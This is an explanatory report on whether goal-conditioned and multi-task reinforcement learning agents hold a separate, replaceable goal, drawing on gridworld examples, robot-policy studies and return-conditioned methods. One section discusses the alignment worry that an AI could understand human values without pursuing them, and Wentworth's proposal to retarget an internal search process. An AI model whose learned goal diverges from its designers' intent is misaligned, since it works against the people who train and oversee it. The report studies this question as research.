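# Whether goal-conditioned and multi-task reinforcement learning produces agents with a separate, replaceable goal

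## What is a separable goal input, and how would one test for it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the standard form, the agent has one task, such as winning at chess, and is trained on the reward for that task. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single agent on many goals. On each attempt, the agent receives a description of the current goal along with observations of its surroundings. The goal may be a place to reach, a score to achieve, a reward function or a sentence in English. Multi-task reinforcement learning is the wider field, in which the surroundings may also differ from task to task.

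Goal-conditioned and multi-task reinforcement learning might give an agent knowledge of its environment that is useful for any goal, along with a separate goal that someone can replace without retraining. It might instead leave the knowledge and the goal mixed together. A very small world is enough to introduce the terms needed to distinguish these outcomes.

### A world of nine squares

In a simple example, an agent moves around a three-by-three grid. The squares are numbered from left to right, with 1 to 3 in the top row, 4 to 6 in the middle and 7 to 9 at the bottom. A wall separates squares 5 and 6. The agent's current square is the *state*, and its four *actions* are up, down, left and right. A move into the wall or off the edge leaves the agent where it was. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Here every probability is 0 or 1,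 so a list of 36 outcomes (nine squares times four actions) specifies the dynamics completely. Anything inside an agent from which one could predict those outcomes counts as a *world model*.

Suppose the goal is on square 6. The agent gets a *reward* of 1 on the step that reaches it and 0 on every other step, and the episode ends on arrival. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, often with later rewards discounted, for instance by a factor of 0.9 for each step of delay. With this discount, the best return from square 5 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, because the shortest way round the wall takes three moves. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes, and is usually a neural network. The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For the best policy in this grid, it equals 0.9 to the power *d* − 1, where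 *d* is the number of moves to the goal.

Then move the goal to square 4.

| Square | Best move, goal on 6 | Value | Best move, goal on 4 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.81 | down | 1 |
| 2 | right | 0.9 | left or down | 0.9 |
| 3 | down | 1 | left | 0.81 |
| 5 | up or down | 0.81 | left | 1 |

The bottom row mirrors the top one. In each of these squares, the old best move is now a mistake, but the 36 outcomes and the position of the wall are unchanged.

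*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey, builds the same division into its definitions. A reinforcement learning problem consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a distribution of starting states and a reward function. Only the reward function expresses an objective. A multi-goal problem replaces the single reward function with a set of them and keeps everything else the same. The survey defines a goal as a compact description, which goes into the network, paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. A *goal-conditioned policy* chooses its action based on both the current state and the goal.

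So the mathematics separates world from goal cleanly. Nothing obliges a trained network to do the same.

### Interface, behaviour and interior

A network has *interface separation* if it has a distinct input or component for the goal, which can be checked from its architecture. *Behavioural separation* is a stronger property: changing only the goal makes the agent pursue the new goal competently. A network has *internal separation* if, between input and output, one part carries knowledge that serves every goal and another part carries the goal, so that editing the second part alone redirects the agent.

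An agent can receive a goal input and ignore it. Suppose that in training the agent always starts in the top row when the goal is on 6, and in the bottom row when the goal is on 4. A network can then score perfectly without using the goal input, by going right along the top row and down at the end, or left along the bottom row and up at the end. If that network starts on square 1 with the goal set to 4, it will go to 6.

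Robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models often make this mistake. These models are networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They learn mostly by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, but the instruction is still a goal input. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, along with two related models that also learn to predict future video. In LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, they kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. Depending on the model, the arm still went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and it went for the new one in at most 13%. On real robots, π0.5 headed for the old object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

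The new instruction had still entered the network. Jiang and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a given piece of information from a network's internal activations, and these recovered the newly named object almost perfectly. This result is a little less striking because the probes read the activations at the words of the instruction itself, where the name went in, but it does rule out the possibility that the network never registered the target. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports a cruder case, in which a policy carried out its usual pick-and-place task after the experimenters replaced the instruction with a string of meaningless letters.

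An agent can reach every goal it is given without having one map that serves all of them. The nine-square agent, trained on all nine goals from every starting square, might reach each goal by the shortest route using nine separate routines, with the goal input merely selecting one. The network would then store the wall's position nine times, and no single part of it would hold the map. Its behaviour would not reveal this until something changed. If we removed the wall and retrained the agent on goal 4 alone, it would learn to step left from square 6. Given goal 5 next, an agent with one shared map would also step left from square 6, while an agent with nine routines would still go the long way round, through squares 3 and 2.

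Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found behaviour that looks much like the nine routines. They contrast a grounded policy, which works out what the instruction refers to in the present scene, with an idealised lookup policy, which finds the most similar training instruction and replays the movements that went with it. The two are indistinguishable on familiar tasks, so the researchers altered instructions or scenes in 381 trials with π0.5. In 69% of trials the arm produced a known behaviour. It usually repeated the original task, but in 15% of all trials it carried out a different task from its training. It met the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27%. In nine trials that both swapped two objects and shifted them, the arm tracked the wrong object to its exact new position, so the problem was not poor perception. Chen and colleagues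 use "retrieval-like" to describe how such trials match known behaviour, not to make a claim about the mechanism. Even so, an instruction can work as an input by switching between known routines, without those routines drawing on any shared knowledge.

### The swap test

The natural way to test for a separable goal is a *swap test*. One changes the goal, at the input or inside the network, while keeping the weights, starting state and observation fixed, and measures whether the agent competently pursues the new goal. In the grid, one starts the agent on square 5 with the goal set to 6, then starts it there again with the goal set to 4. The agent would pass if it reached 6 in three moves and 4 in one.

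If the agent trained on every goal in the test, passing doesn't show whether it learned one map of the squares or a separate routine for each of the nine. The experimenter therefore has to hold some goals back, for instance by training the agent on eight squares and testing it on the ninth. Success on the ninth is *zero-shot*, meaning that the agent performs the new task without further training on it. Even a held-out goal can be too easy if it is so close to the trained ones that a blend of two old routines happens to reach it. Success is stronger evidence of shared knowledge when the new goal is further from those in training.

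The test must also measure whether the agent pursues the new goal, since it is easy to stop an agent from pursuing the old one. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, success on the LIBERO tasks that share one scene fell from about 97% or 98% to between 4% and 12%. This shows that behaviour in that suite depends on the instruction, but not that a different valid instruction can send the arm somewhere else.

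The same problem arises with interventions inside the network. Chen and colleagues ran 200 trials in which, at every decision, they replaced the internal state that π0.5 uses to generate movements with the state computed from another task's opening image and instruction. The arm failed the original task in all 200 trials, though it had completed it in all 200 controls. In 109 trials the arm ended up nearer to the other task's object, which happened in none of the controls. The result for GR00T N1.7 was similar, at 121 trials. The intervention therefore redirected the arm's motion rather than only disrupting it, but neither model ever completed the other task. That failure is hard to interpret, because the replacement also removed the model's live view of the scene and left the arm acting on an outdated image.

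Finally, an agent may appear to follow its goal input when it could have guessed the goal from the observation. To check for this, one can train a baseline that never receives the goal. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy with the instructions masked out. On the three LIBERO suites where each scene has only one task, this policy succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of trials, compared with 92.0% to 98.8% for a policy that could read the instructions. On the fourth suite, where one scene allows several tasks, the masked policy succeeded in 9.8% of trials, compared with 97.4%. High scores on the first three suites are therefore almost no evidence that a policy follows instructions.

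Lian and colleagues also give the reason in a single inequality:

*I*(instruction; action | scene) ≤ *H*(instruction | scene)

The information that actions carry about the instruction, once the scene is known, cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If the scene fully reveals the task, both are zero, and imitation gives the network no incentive to learn what the instruction adds. Probe results also need to account for what the scene reveals. Finding the goal in an agent's activations shows little unless the probe outperforms the same kind of probe applied to the raw observation.

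A failed swap test is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examines robot policies that reach for an object's familiar place after someone has moved the object. Policies that registered the new position well can fail in much the same way as policies that registered it poorly, so behaviour alone does not distinguish them. An agent can therefore fail when its input is changed and still contain an internal representation that a targeted edit could use. A failure also does not show that the architecture is incapable of doing better. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction calls for different movements in visibly different scenes, and trained on each demonstration together with its counterpart. On a real robot arm, with the number of demonstrations held equal, success at unseen positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40.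 Many of these robots' failures seem to come from training data that did not require them to choose between movements based on the scene.

### Knowing without caring, and retargeting

The answer matters to AI safety researchers because, if knowledge and goal are separate, an AI could understand human values very well and not pursue them, just as the agent in the grid can know exactly how to reach square 4 and still walk to square 6. The AI could use its knowledge of what people want to predict their behavior. Better knowledge would make it more effective at pursuing whatever goal it had, but would not by itself improve that goal.

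In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed a remedy based on the same separation, which is to "just retarget the search". He assumes that a capable AI ends up with an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values or what the user intends. He also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the network that can take in many different goals and find plans for each. An engineer with very good interpretability tools (methods for working out what the parts of a network compute) would then locate the concept and the search process, and rewire the search to aim at the concept. In this report's terms, this is an internal swap test with a benign target.

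Wentworth claimed that the scheme would remove the problem of inner alignment, the risk that a network ends up with a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. The designers would still have to decide which target to choose. He doubted that the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expected that engineers would have to repeat the retargeting throughout training, starting while the search process was only partly formed, and he granted that either assumption might fail.

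The comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* focus on the second assumption. One critic argued that search takes a lot of computation and training selects for efficiency, so a real network would rely on shortcuts specific to its goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose tables of solved endgames would be useless if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning. Wentworth replied that good shortcuts tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For instance, straight-line distance helps in finding a route between any two points in a maze. This is the same disagreement as the one between one map and nine routines, but at a scale where it matters much more, and experiments on trained agents provide direct evidence about it.

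Those agents differ in how explicitly they receive their goal. In the most explicit case, the goal is a target state given as an input, as in universal value functions, which estimate value from a state and a goal together. Other agents receive a desired return, a new reward function for an existing world model, a vector of reward weights, or a written instruction, and in some designs one part of the agent sets a subgoal for another. Agents trained on a single fixed reward have no goal input, so researchers who want to change their goal have to look for it in the activations or weights. In the least explicit case, the goal changes between episodes and the agent must infer it from the rewards it receives.

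## How does one network learn to pursue many goals?

In *Learning to Achieve Goals*, Kaelbling (1993) observed that existing standard methods could handle changing goals but made no use of the problem's special structure. One such method was Q-learning, which estimates the expected return from each action in each state. Her alternative, DG-learning, transferred knowledge well between goals and beat Q-learning in a moderately large artificial world where actions had uncertain results.

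The environment's dynamics stay the same when the goal changes, so a network can use the same experience to learn about many goals. In the nine-square grid, a step down from square 2 to square 5 gives information about how to reach every square, whichever one the agent was heading for.

### One value function for each goal

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) describes a wheeled robot with many small learners, called demons, that each learn the answer to one question about the robot's world. Some predict things such as how long the robot will take to stop. Others learn to achieve something, such as the highest possible reading from a particular sensor, each with its own reward function, value function and policy. The robot can follow only one policy at a time, so nearly all the demons have to learn about their own policy from actions that another policy chose, which is called *off-policy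 learning*.

In one experiment, a robot spun at random for 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each, while eight demons learned to maximise eight different sensors. The researchers occasionally paused the learning and let each demon control the robot in turn. By the end, all eight performed close to the best possible. One demon learning from its own behaviour needed about 25,000 steps, so learning eight goals took only four times as long as learning one. In another experiment, the robot wandered around a pen for about 8.5 hours. A demon trained afterwards on the recording could typically turn the robot round and drive it straight to a light, even though the robot had never been trying to reach the light during the recording.

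The demons shared their experience but not what they learned from it. Each one computes its values as a sum of products:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *θ* · *φ*(*s*, *a*)

Here *φ*(*s*, *a*) is a long list of features describing the sensor readings and the action, and *θ* is the demon's list of weights. All the demons use the same features, which the researchers fixed in advance by cutting each sensor's range into intervals. The features therefore contain no knowledge of what happens next, and all of that knowledge is in each demon's own weights. Horde was deliberately built much like the agent with nine routines, so a new goal requires a new demon and more learning.

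### One value function for every goal

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the collection of demons with a single function, *V*(*s*, *g*), which gives the expected return from state *s* if the agent does its best to achieve goal *g*. With a version that also takes an action, *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*), the agent can act by comparing the values of the available actions for its current goal and choosing the one with the highest value.

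A network can compute this function in two ways. The *concatenated* design joins the numbers describing the state and the goal into one list and passes it through an ordinary network, so state and goal can mix from the first layer on. The *two-stream* design uses one network, *φ*, to turn the state into a short list of numbers called an embedding, and another, *ψ*, to do the same for the goal. State and goal interact only in the last step, when a simple function combines the two embeddings into a value. Usually this is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The dot-product formula resembles Horde's, except that the features are learned and a network produces the goal's weights from a description of the goal.

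A corridor of five cells shows what this makes possible. Let *V*(*s*, *g*) be 0.9 to the power of the distance between *s* and *g*. This applies one more step of discounting than in the grid, so a goal has value 1 when the agent is already there. One of these values is missing.

| Agent's cell | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | ? |
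| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

For goals 2, 3 and 4, the top row is exactly 0.9 times the row below it. If the pattern holds for goal 5, the missing value is 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656, which is correct. This works even if the agent has never started from cell 1 with goal 5.

Schaul and colleagues exploit regularities like this by training the two-stream network in two stages.

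1. They put the known values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They then look for a short list of numbers for each row, and one for each column, such that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list comes close to the entry where they cross. This is called factorising the table, and the length of the lists is the rank of the factorisation. The procedure ignores what the states and goals actually are.
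2. They train *φ* to produce each row's list from a description of the state, and *ψ* to produce each column's list from a description of the goal.

Reproducing the corridor table exactly takes lists of five numbers. With lists of two, the best approximation for goal 5 gives cells 1 to 5 the values 0.63, 0.73, 0.85, 0.94 and 0.95. The last should be 1, but the values still rise all the way to the goal. The same holds for the other four goals, so an agent that always steps to the neighbouring cell with the higher value reaches all five. Schaul and colleagues also found, in a maze of four rooms, that the policy was nearly optimal at a low rank, while the values kept getting more accurate as the rank increased.

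Suppose the column for goal 5 is blank. The first stage can't fill it in, because any list of numbers would fit an empty column equally well. The estimates then depend on how the goal is described to *ψ*. If the description is the cell's position along the corridor, *ψ* may continue the pattern it learned from goals 1 to 4, but an arbitrary label doesn't indicate that the new goal is next to cell 4. The distance between two cells is the same in both directions, so the row for an agent in cell 5 contains the same numbers as the missing column. A network that processes states and goals in the same way can therefore use what it learned about cell 5 as a state to start learning about it as a goal.

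### How far the values generalise

Schaul and colleagues tested both kinds of gap, scoring policies on a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the best possible. As they removed more individual entries from the table, the policy got worse only gradually.

"Universal Value Function Approximators" also tested goals that were absent from training. It used Lava World, a grid with deadly squares and, in the larger versions, doors that take the agent to the next room. In a single room, the network trained on a random half of the possible goals, with both states and goals given as images of the room. Its value estimates for the other half were good enough to be useful. In a three-room version, a network already trained on one set of goals needed about 1,000 samples to do well on a new set, compared with 100,000 for an untrained network. This is good evidence that some of what the network had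 learned was useful for more than one goal, although it still needed some training on the new goals.

When a network trains on a random half of the goals, most held-out goals are next to a trained one. The harder test used the maze of four rooms, with training goals in three rooms and test goals in the fourth. During training, the network had seen the fourth room's squares as possible agent positions, and its two streams shared features so that it could apply this knowledge to those squares as goals. Its policy scored about 24%, well above chance, and the agent was likely to reach the test goals, but this is far below the competence needed to pass a swap test.

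In these tests the researchers supplied the correct values. To learn from reward alone, they first trained a set of Horde's demons and used the demons' estimates to fill in the table. In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, each goal was a pellet for the player to eat, described by its screen coordinates. After training on 29 demons, the network produced value maps for five other pellets that resembled those learned by separate demons. The researchers also trained a network directly from experience, without demons. Learning tended to be unstable and the policy was not optimal, but it generalised well once training covered about a quarter of the state-goal pairs. This network replaced the dot product with the discount factor raised to the power of the distance between the two embeddings. With this function, the corridor's whole table can be reproduced exactly from each cell's position, a single number.

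*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) attributes this kind of generalisation to the network's ability to interpolate between the task descriptions it has seen. (The paper's own method adds successor features, which split a value function in a different way.) The results fit this explanation, since performance was good among the training goals and much weaker in a room without any.

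### Learning from the wrong goal

A reward that arrives only at the goal is hard to learn from, because an untrained agent seldom reaches it. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) solved this in *Hindsight Experience Replay* with *hindsight relabelling*, which treats a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal. In their set-up, the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step that leaves the goal unachieved and 0 otherwise. The corridor example shows how the method works.

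1. The agent starts in cell 2 with cell 5 as its goal, and wanders to 3, back to 2 and then to 1.
2. The program stores the three steps in a memory together with the goal the agent had. All three earn −1, so they contain almost no information about how to reach anything.
3. The program picks a state that the episode did reach, such as cell 1, and stores the same steps again with that as the goal. It recalculates the rewards, and the step from 2 to 1 now earns 0.
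4. The network trains on random samples from the memory, which contains both versions.

Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that the third step is valid because the goal influences the agent's actions but not the environment's dynamics. The method also needs an off-policy learning algorithm, because the agent was not trying to reach cell 1 when it acted.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" first tests relabelling on a puzzle in which the state is a row of *n* bits (zeros and ones), each action flips one bit, and the target is a random pattern. Without relabelling, a standard algorithm solved the puzzle for at most 13 bits, which allow 8,192 patterns. With relabelling, it easily handled up to 50 bits, which allow about 10¹⁵.

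They then simulated a robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box to a target on a table, hitting a puck so that it slides to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a target in the air. The learning algorithm solved none of them on its own. With a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, it made some progress, but only on sliding. With relabelling, the agent solved all three almost perfectly, provided that the substitute goals came from later in the same episode. Substitutes drawn at random from all of training worked much less well. On a physical robot, the lifting policy at first succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. It had trained on perfect position readings. After the researchers retrained it with noise in those readings, it succeeded in 5 of 5.

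Andrychowicz and colleagues found that relabelling helped even when every episode had the same goal, and that learning was faster still when the goals varied. They therefore recommend training on many goals even if only one matters. This result is evidence that the network shares knowledge between goals. If it learned an unrelated routine for each goal, practice on the others would use up time without improving the one that matters.

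The robot results are weaker evidence about new goals because the test targets came from the same region as the training targets. For pushing, that region was a square 30 cm across, and the box counted as having reached its target if it was within 7 cm. Few targets in such a square are far from one the agent had practised.

Relabelling can also distort what the agent learns about its environment. Suppose an action gets the agent past a cliff once in ten attempts and sends it over the edge the other nine times. Relabelling assigns the nine falls to the goal of reaching the bottom and the one success to the goal of reaching the far side, so the action never fails in the relabelled data for the far side. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Schroecker and Isbell, 2020) calls this hindsight bias and gives an example in which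 an agent trained with relabelling takes a short path beside a cliff, even though random slips make a longer path safer. The original method also keeps a copy of every episode with its original goal, so some failures remain in the data, but the combined data still overstate the action's chance of success.

Schroecker and Isbell show that relabelling is equivalent to changing the dynamics so that actions are more likely to lead to the goal. This matters more for the question of separation than the occasional fall does. An agent with this bias has a slightly different picture of the world for each goal, one in which that goal is easier to reach than it really is. The bit-flipping puzzle avoids the problem because each of its actions has only one possible result.

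### Estimating how likely a goal is

Schroecker and Isbell's remedy starts from an identity. If the reward is 1 − *γ* whenever the agent is at the goal and 0 otherwise, where *γ* is the discount factor, then the value of an action is a probability:

*Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) = (1 − *γ*) × the sum over *t* of *γ*ᵗ × *P*(at *g* after *t* steps, starting with *a* in *s*)

This is the chance that the agent is at *g* at a random future moment, with nearer moments more likely to be chosen. An agent can estimate it from records of where its actions led, without receiving a reward.

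Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates the same probability by comparison. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, set out how it works. One network embeds a state and action as *φ*(*s*, *a*), and another embeds a possible future state as *ψ*(*g*). Training takes a batch of state-action pairs from the agent's experience, and for each pair a state that the agent reached some random number of steps later. For each of these later states, the networks have to pick out the pair that led to it, by giving that combination a higher dot product than the others. After training, the dot product approximates

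*φ*(*s*, *a*) · *ψ*(*g*) = log *p*(*g* | *s*, *a*) − log *p*(*g*)

where *p*(*g* | *s*, *a*) is the discounted probability above and *p*(*g*) is its average over the agent's experience. A result of 0 means that the action makes *g* no more likely than usual. An action that doubles the probability scores log 2, or about 0.69. To pursue *g*, the agent favours actions with high scores.

Bastankhah and colleagues studied an extreme version in which the agent attempts one difficult goal throughout its training. It gets no reward, no demonstrations and no easier goals along the way, and yet it explores well enough to find the goal. They explain this with an assumption about what training achieves, namely that *φ*(*s*, *a*) ends up equal to the average embedding of the states that follow. It then follows that

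*φ*(*s*, *a*) · *ψ*(*g*) = the average of *ψ*(future state) · *ψ*(*g*)

so the agent behaves as if it earned a reward for visiting states whose embeddings resemble the goal's. At the start of training all the embeddings are alike, and everywhere looks like the goal. As the agent passes through a region without finding the goal, training makes the embeddings of that region less similar to it, and the agent moves on. Once it does find the goal, the similarity rises along the successful route.

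They tested how much of this depends on short embeddings. In a small version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, they stored one embedding for each state in a table. The agent still explored efficiently, so neural networks were not the source of the advantage. When they instead stored a separate similarity score for every pair of state and goal, the agent needed roughly 100 times as many samples. Updating one of those scores leaves the others unchanged, whereas changing a state's embedding changes its score for every goal at once.

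Other experiments changed the embeddings directly. In a four-room maze, Bastankhah and colleagues fixed the embeddings of a patch of floor to match the goal's. The agent visited the room containing the patch far more often, and it frequently detoured to the patch even on trips that ended at the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite of the goal's embedding, the agent avoided it and found other routes, both during training and afterwards. These interventions show that the embeddings steer the agent. They come close to an internal swap test, but they changed the agent's representation of certain places rather than of its goal.

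### What the two streams separate

In a two-stream network, one can replace *ψ*(*g*) with the embedding of a different goal, change nothing else, and immediately get the values for the new goal. This satisfies part of the definition of internal separation, but only because the designers built the network that way. The experiments show that a network with this structure can learn and that sharing makes it learn faster. They are not evidence that training tends to produce this structure.

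The two streams also don't divide neatly into knowledge and goal. Suppose someone locks a door between cells 3 and 4 of the corridor. The value of being in cell 1 with goal 5 drops from 0.656 to 0, while the value with goal 3 stays the same. At least one stream has to change, and with short embeddings both usually will. The layout of the corridor is in the goal embeddings as well as the state embeddings. Schaul and colleagues saw this in Lava World, where a plot of either set of embeddings reproduced the loop and the dead end in the room's layout. So *ψ*(*g*) encodes much of the layout as well as the destination, and swapping in a new goal only works if *ψ* has learned where that goal is. If *ψ* has learned this badly, we would expect a poor result like the one in the fourth room.

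The state side has a similar complication in the contrastive method. The network *φ* never receives the goal, but it learns from what the agent did next, which depended on the goals the agent was pursuing. If an agent in the corridor always headed for cell 5, stepping left from cell 3 would hardly ever lead to cell 1 in its records, because the agent would turn round. If cell 1 were then inserted as the goal, every action would get a low score. Left might still score higher than right, and the agent would then go the correct way, but the scores would reflect its old habit of heading for cell 5. Training on varied goals would weaken this effect.

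With a small set of actions, the agent can choose directly from the dot products, so a new *ψ*(*g*) is enough to redirect it. For continuous movements, Bastankhah and colleagues train a separate policy network that receives both the state and the target. The value estimate represents the goal separately, but this does not guarantee that the policy network does so internally.

### Networks that only concatenate

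Andrychowicz and colleagues used the concatenated design throughout, and their agents had behavioural separation at least within the range of goals they trained on. Their network for the 50-bit puzzle had a single hidden layer of 256 units, far too small to store 10¹⁵ routines, so it must have learned something that applies to many targets. That could be as simple as flipping any bit that differs from the target. A network could implement this rule as 50 small comparisons, each combining one bit of the state with one bit of the goal. It would generalise almost perfectly without having a part that holds the goal or a part that holds a map. Success on new goals therefore rules out one routine per goal, but it doesn't show how the network is organised internally.

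The training objective also does not determine whether a network keeps the goal separate from the state, because correct values get the same score even if the first layer blends the two. Schaul and colleagues trained a concatenated network alongside their two-stream ones, but they compared learning speed and performance, and plotted embeddings only for the two-stream design. Andrychowicz and colleagues measured success rates and did not look for a goal representation in the hidden layers.

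In the robot experiments, some of the blending happened before the network received any input. The policy was given the target's position relative to the object, so the goal input changed whenever the object moved. This probably makes the task easier, because a box 10 cm to the left of its target needs much the same push anywhere on the table. Someone looking inside that network for a goal that stays fixed during an episode may not find one, because the network never received one as input and had no obvious need to reconstruct it.

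## How closely does behaviour follow a requested return?

A goal input can also be a number that specifies the return the agent should obtain. Researchers label past episodes with the returns they earned and train a network to imitate the recorded actions, given the label. A user can then request a different level of performance by entering a different number. This approach is called reinforcement learning via supervised learning because the network learns to predict actions and never estimates a value.

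### Commands in upside-down reinforcement learning

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning in 2019, and Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a working algorithm. The agent receives a command with two parts: a desired return, *d*ʳ, and a desired horizon, *d*ʰ, which is the number of steps in which to obtain it. An ordinary action-value function takes an action and predicts a return. The *behaviour function* swaps the two, taking a return and giving a probability for each action:

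*B*(*a*, *s*, *d*ʳ, *d*ʰ) = *P*(the first action is *a* | the agent starts in *s* and earns *d*ʳ in *d*ʰ steps)

In a small environment, one can calculate this by taking all the recorded stretches of behaviour that start in *s*, last *d*ʰ steps and earn *d*ʳ, and working out the fraction that begin with *a*.

Srivastava and colleagues illustrate this with a world of four states. From *s*₀, action *a*₁ earns a reward of 2 and leads to *s*₁, while *a*₂ earns 1 and ends the episode. From *s*₁, the only action, *a*₃, earns −1 and ends the episode. The whole behaviour function fits in a short table.

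| State | Desired return | Desired horizon | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ | 2 | 1 | *a*₁ |
| *s*₀ | 1 | 1 | *a*₂ |
| *s*₀ | 1 | 2 | *a*₁ |
| *s*₁ | −1 | 1 | *a*₃ |

An agent in *s*₀ that must get a return of 1 takes *a*₂ if it has one step and *a*₁ if it has two. After each step, the program subtracts the reward from the desired return and one from the horizon. So if the agent starts with the command "1 in two steps" and *a*₁ gives a reward of 2, the command becomes "−1 in one step", which is the bottom row of the table. If *a*₂ also gave a reward of 2, both actions would satisfy the command "2 in one step", and the function would assign each a probability of one half.

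Larger tasks have too many combinations to count, so a network learns to approximate the function. It trains on stretches of stored episodes, learning to produce each stretch's first action when the command is that stretch's return and length. This is hindsight relabelling with a return, instead of a state, as the goal. To improve performance, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the best episodes so far and asked the agent for returns between the average of the top few and one standard deviation above it.

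They also checked whether a trained agent used the command or had learned one high-scoring policy. For an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, they varied the desired return and averaged 100 episodes at each setting. The correlation between desired and obtained returns was about 0.98, even though most of the later training used episodes with returns near the maximum. This figure comes from a single agent, and some others did not produce very low returns on request. A high correlation also shows only that the two returns rise together, so an agent that always earned twice the requested return would have a correlation of 1.

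Srivastava and colleagues had to design their network carefully to get it to use the command. When they joined the command and the state into one input list, results varied so much between runs that they struggled to find good settings. Networks in which the command multiplies other signals worked better. This design makes it difficult for training to arrive at a policy that ignores the command.

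### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the same idea to a transformer, the kind of network used in large language models. A transformer processes a sequence of items called tokens. The Decision Transformer learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, without any further practice, and each step of an episode contributes three tokens:

*R*₁, *s*₁, *a*₁, *R*₂, *s*₂, *a*₂, …

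Here *R*ₜ is the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from step *t* to the end of the episode. In training it comes from the recording. The network receives the most recent steps, 30 of them in most of the Atari video games, and learns to predict each action from the tokens before it. To run the trained network, the user supplies the first return-to-go:

1. The user enters a target return, such as 10, and the program adds the starting state.
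2. The network predicts an action, and the program carries it out.
3. The program subtracts the reward from the return-to-go. If the action earned 3, the next return-to-go is 7.
4. The program adds the new return-to-go and the new state to the sequence, and repeats from step 2 until the episode ends.

Chen, Lu and colleagues plotted the return the agent obtained against the return they requested, for four Atari games and several simulated robots. The two were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly in *Pong* and for two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In *Seaquest*, the agent could respond to requests above the best return in its data. But that data was poor and left a lot of room for improvement, since the agent's average score was 2.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100. By contrast, *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline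 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance follows the target until the target nears the best return in the data, then drops sharply.

If the Decision Transformer learned a separate routine for each return, low-scoring episodes would not help it achieve high scores. Chen, Lu and colleagues tested this by comparing it with networks that imitated only the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the data. On the robot tasks, where data was plentiful, imitating the top 10% worked just as well, averaging 56.7 to the Decision Transformer's 56.1. The Atari agents trained on only 1% of the available recordings. In *Breakout*, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, the best network trained on selected data scored 108.2, and a network that imitated all of the data without a return input scored 138.9. The Decision Transformer's *Breakout* scores varied widely between runs, and in *Qbert* it did no better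 than plain imitation. Still, the *Breakout* result suggests that it learned things from mediocre play that it could use when asked for a high return.

The transformer may not be essential. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) used a plain network with two hidden layers. Its only input is the current state joined to the desired outcome, which is either a state to reach or an average future reward. This network was competitive with transformers and with methods that learn values in every set of tasks they tried, though it was comparatively weak when the data came from random behaviour. So joining the inputs can work, despite the trouble it caused Srivastava and colleagues. Emmons and colleagues had to tune the network's size carefully, and the best networks were generally larger than is usual in reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the need to represent policies for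 other goals and for lower rewards as well as the best policy. That would fit a network that stores several policies, but a larger network could also hold more shared knowledge.

### When the network bypasses the request

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) found in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* that the original Decision Transformer often misses its target return by a wide margin. They looked for the cause in the network's attention, which lets each token gather information from others using weights that add up to one. In a Decision Transformer they trained on recordings of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, most of the weight in the first attention layer went to state tokens and very little went to return tokens.

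This measurement covers one layer of one network, and a small weight can still have a large effect later on. The robot's behaviour is stronger evidence. Whatever return Tanaka and colleagues requested, the return-to-go fell at a nearly constant rate and ended far below zero. The robot kept collecting reward at about the same rate after it had reached the requested return.

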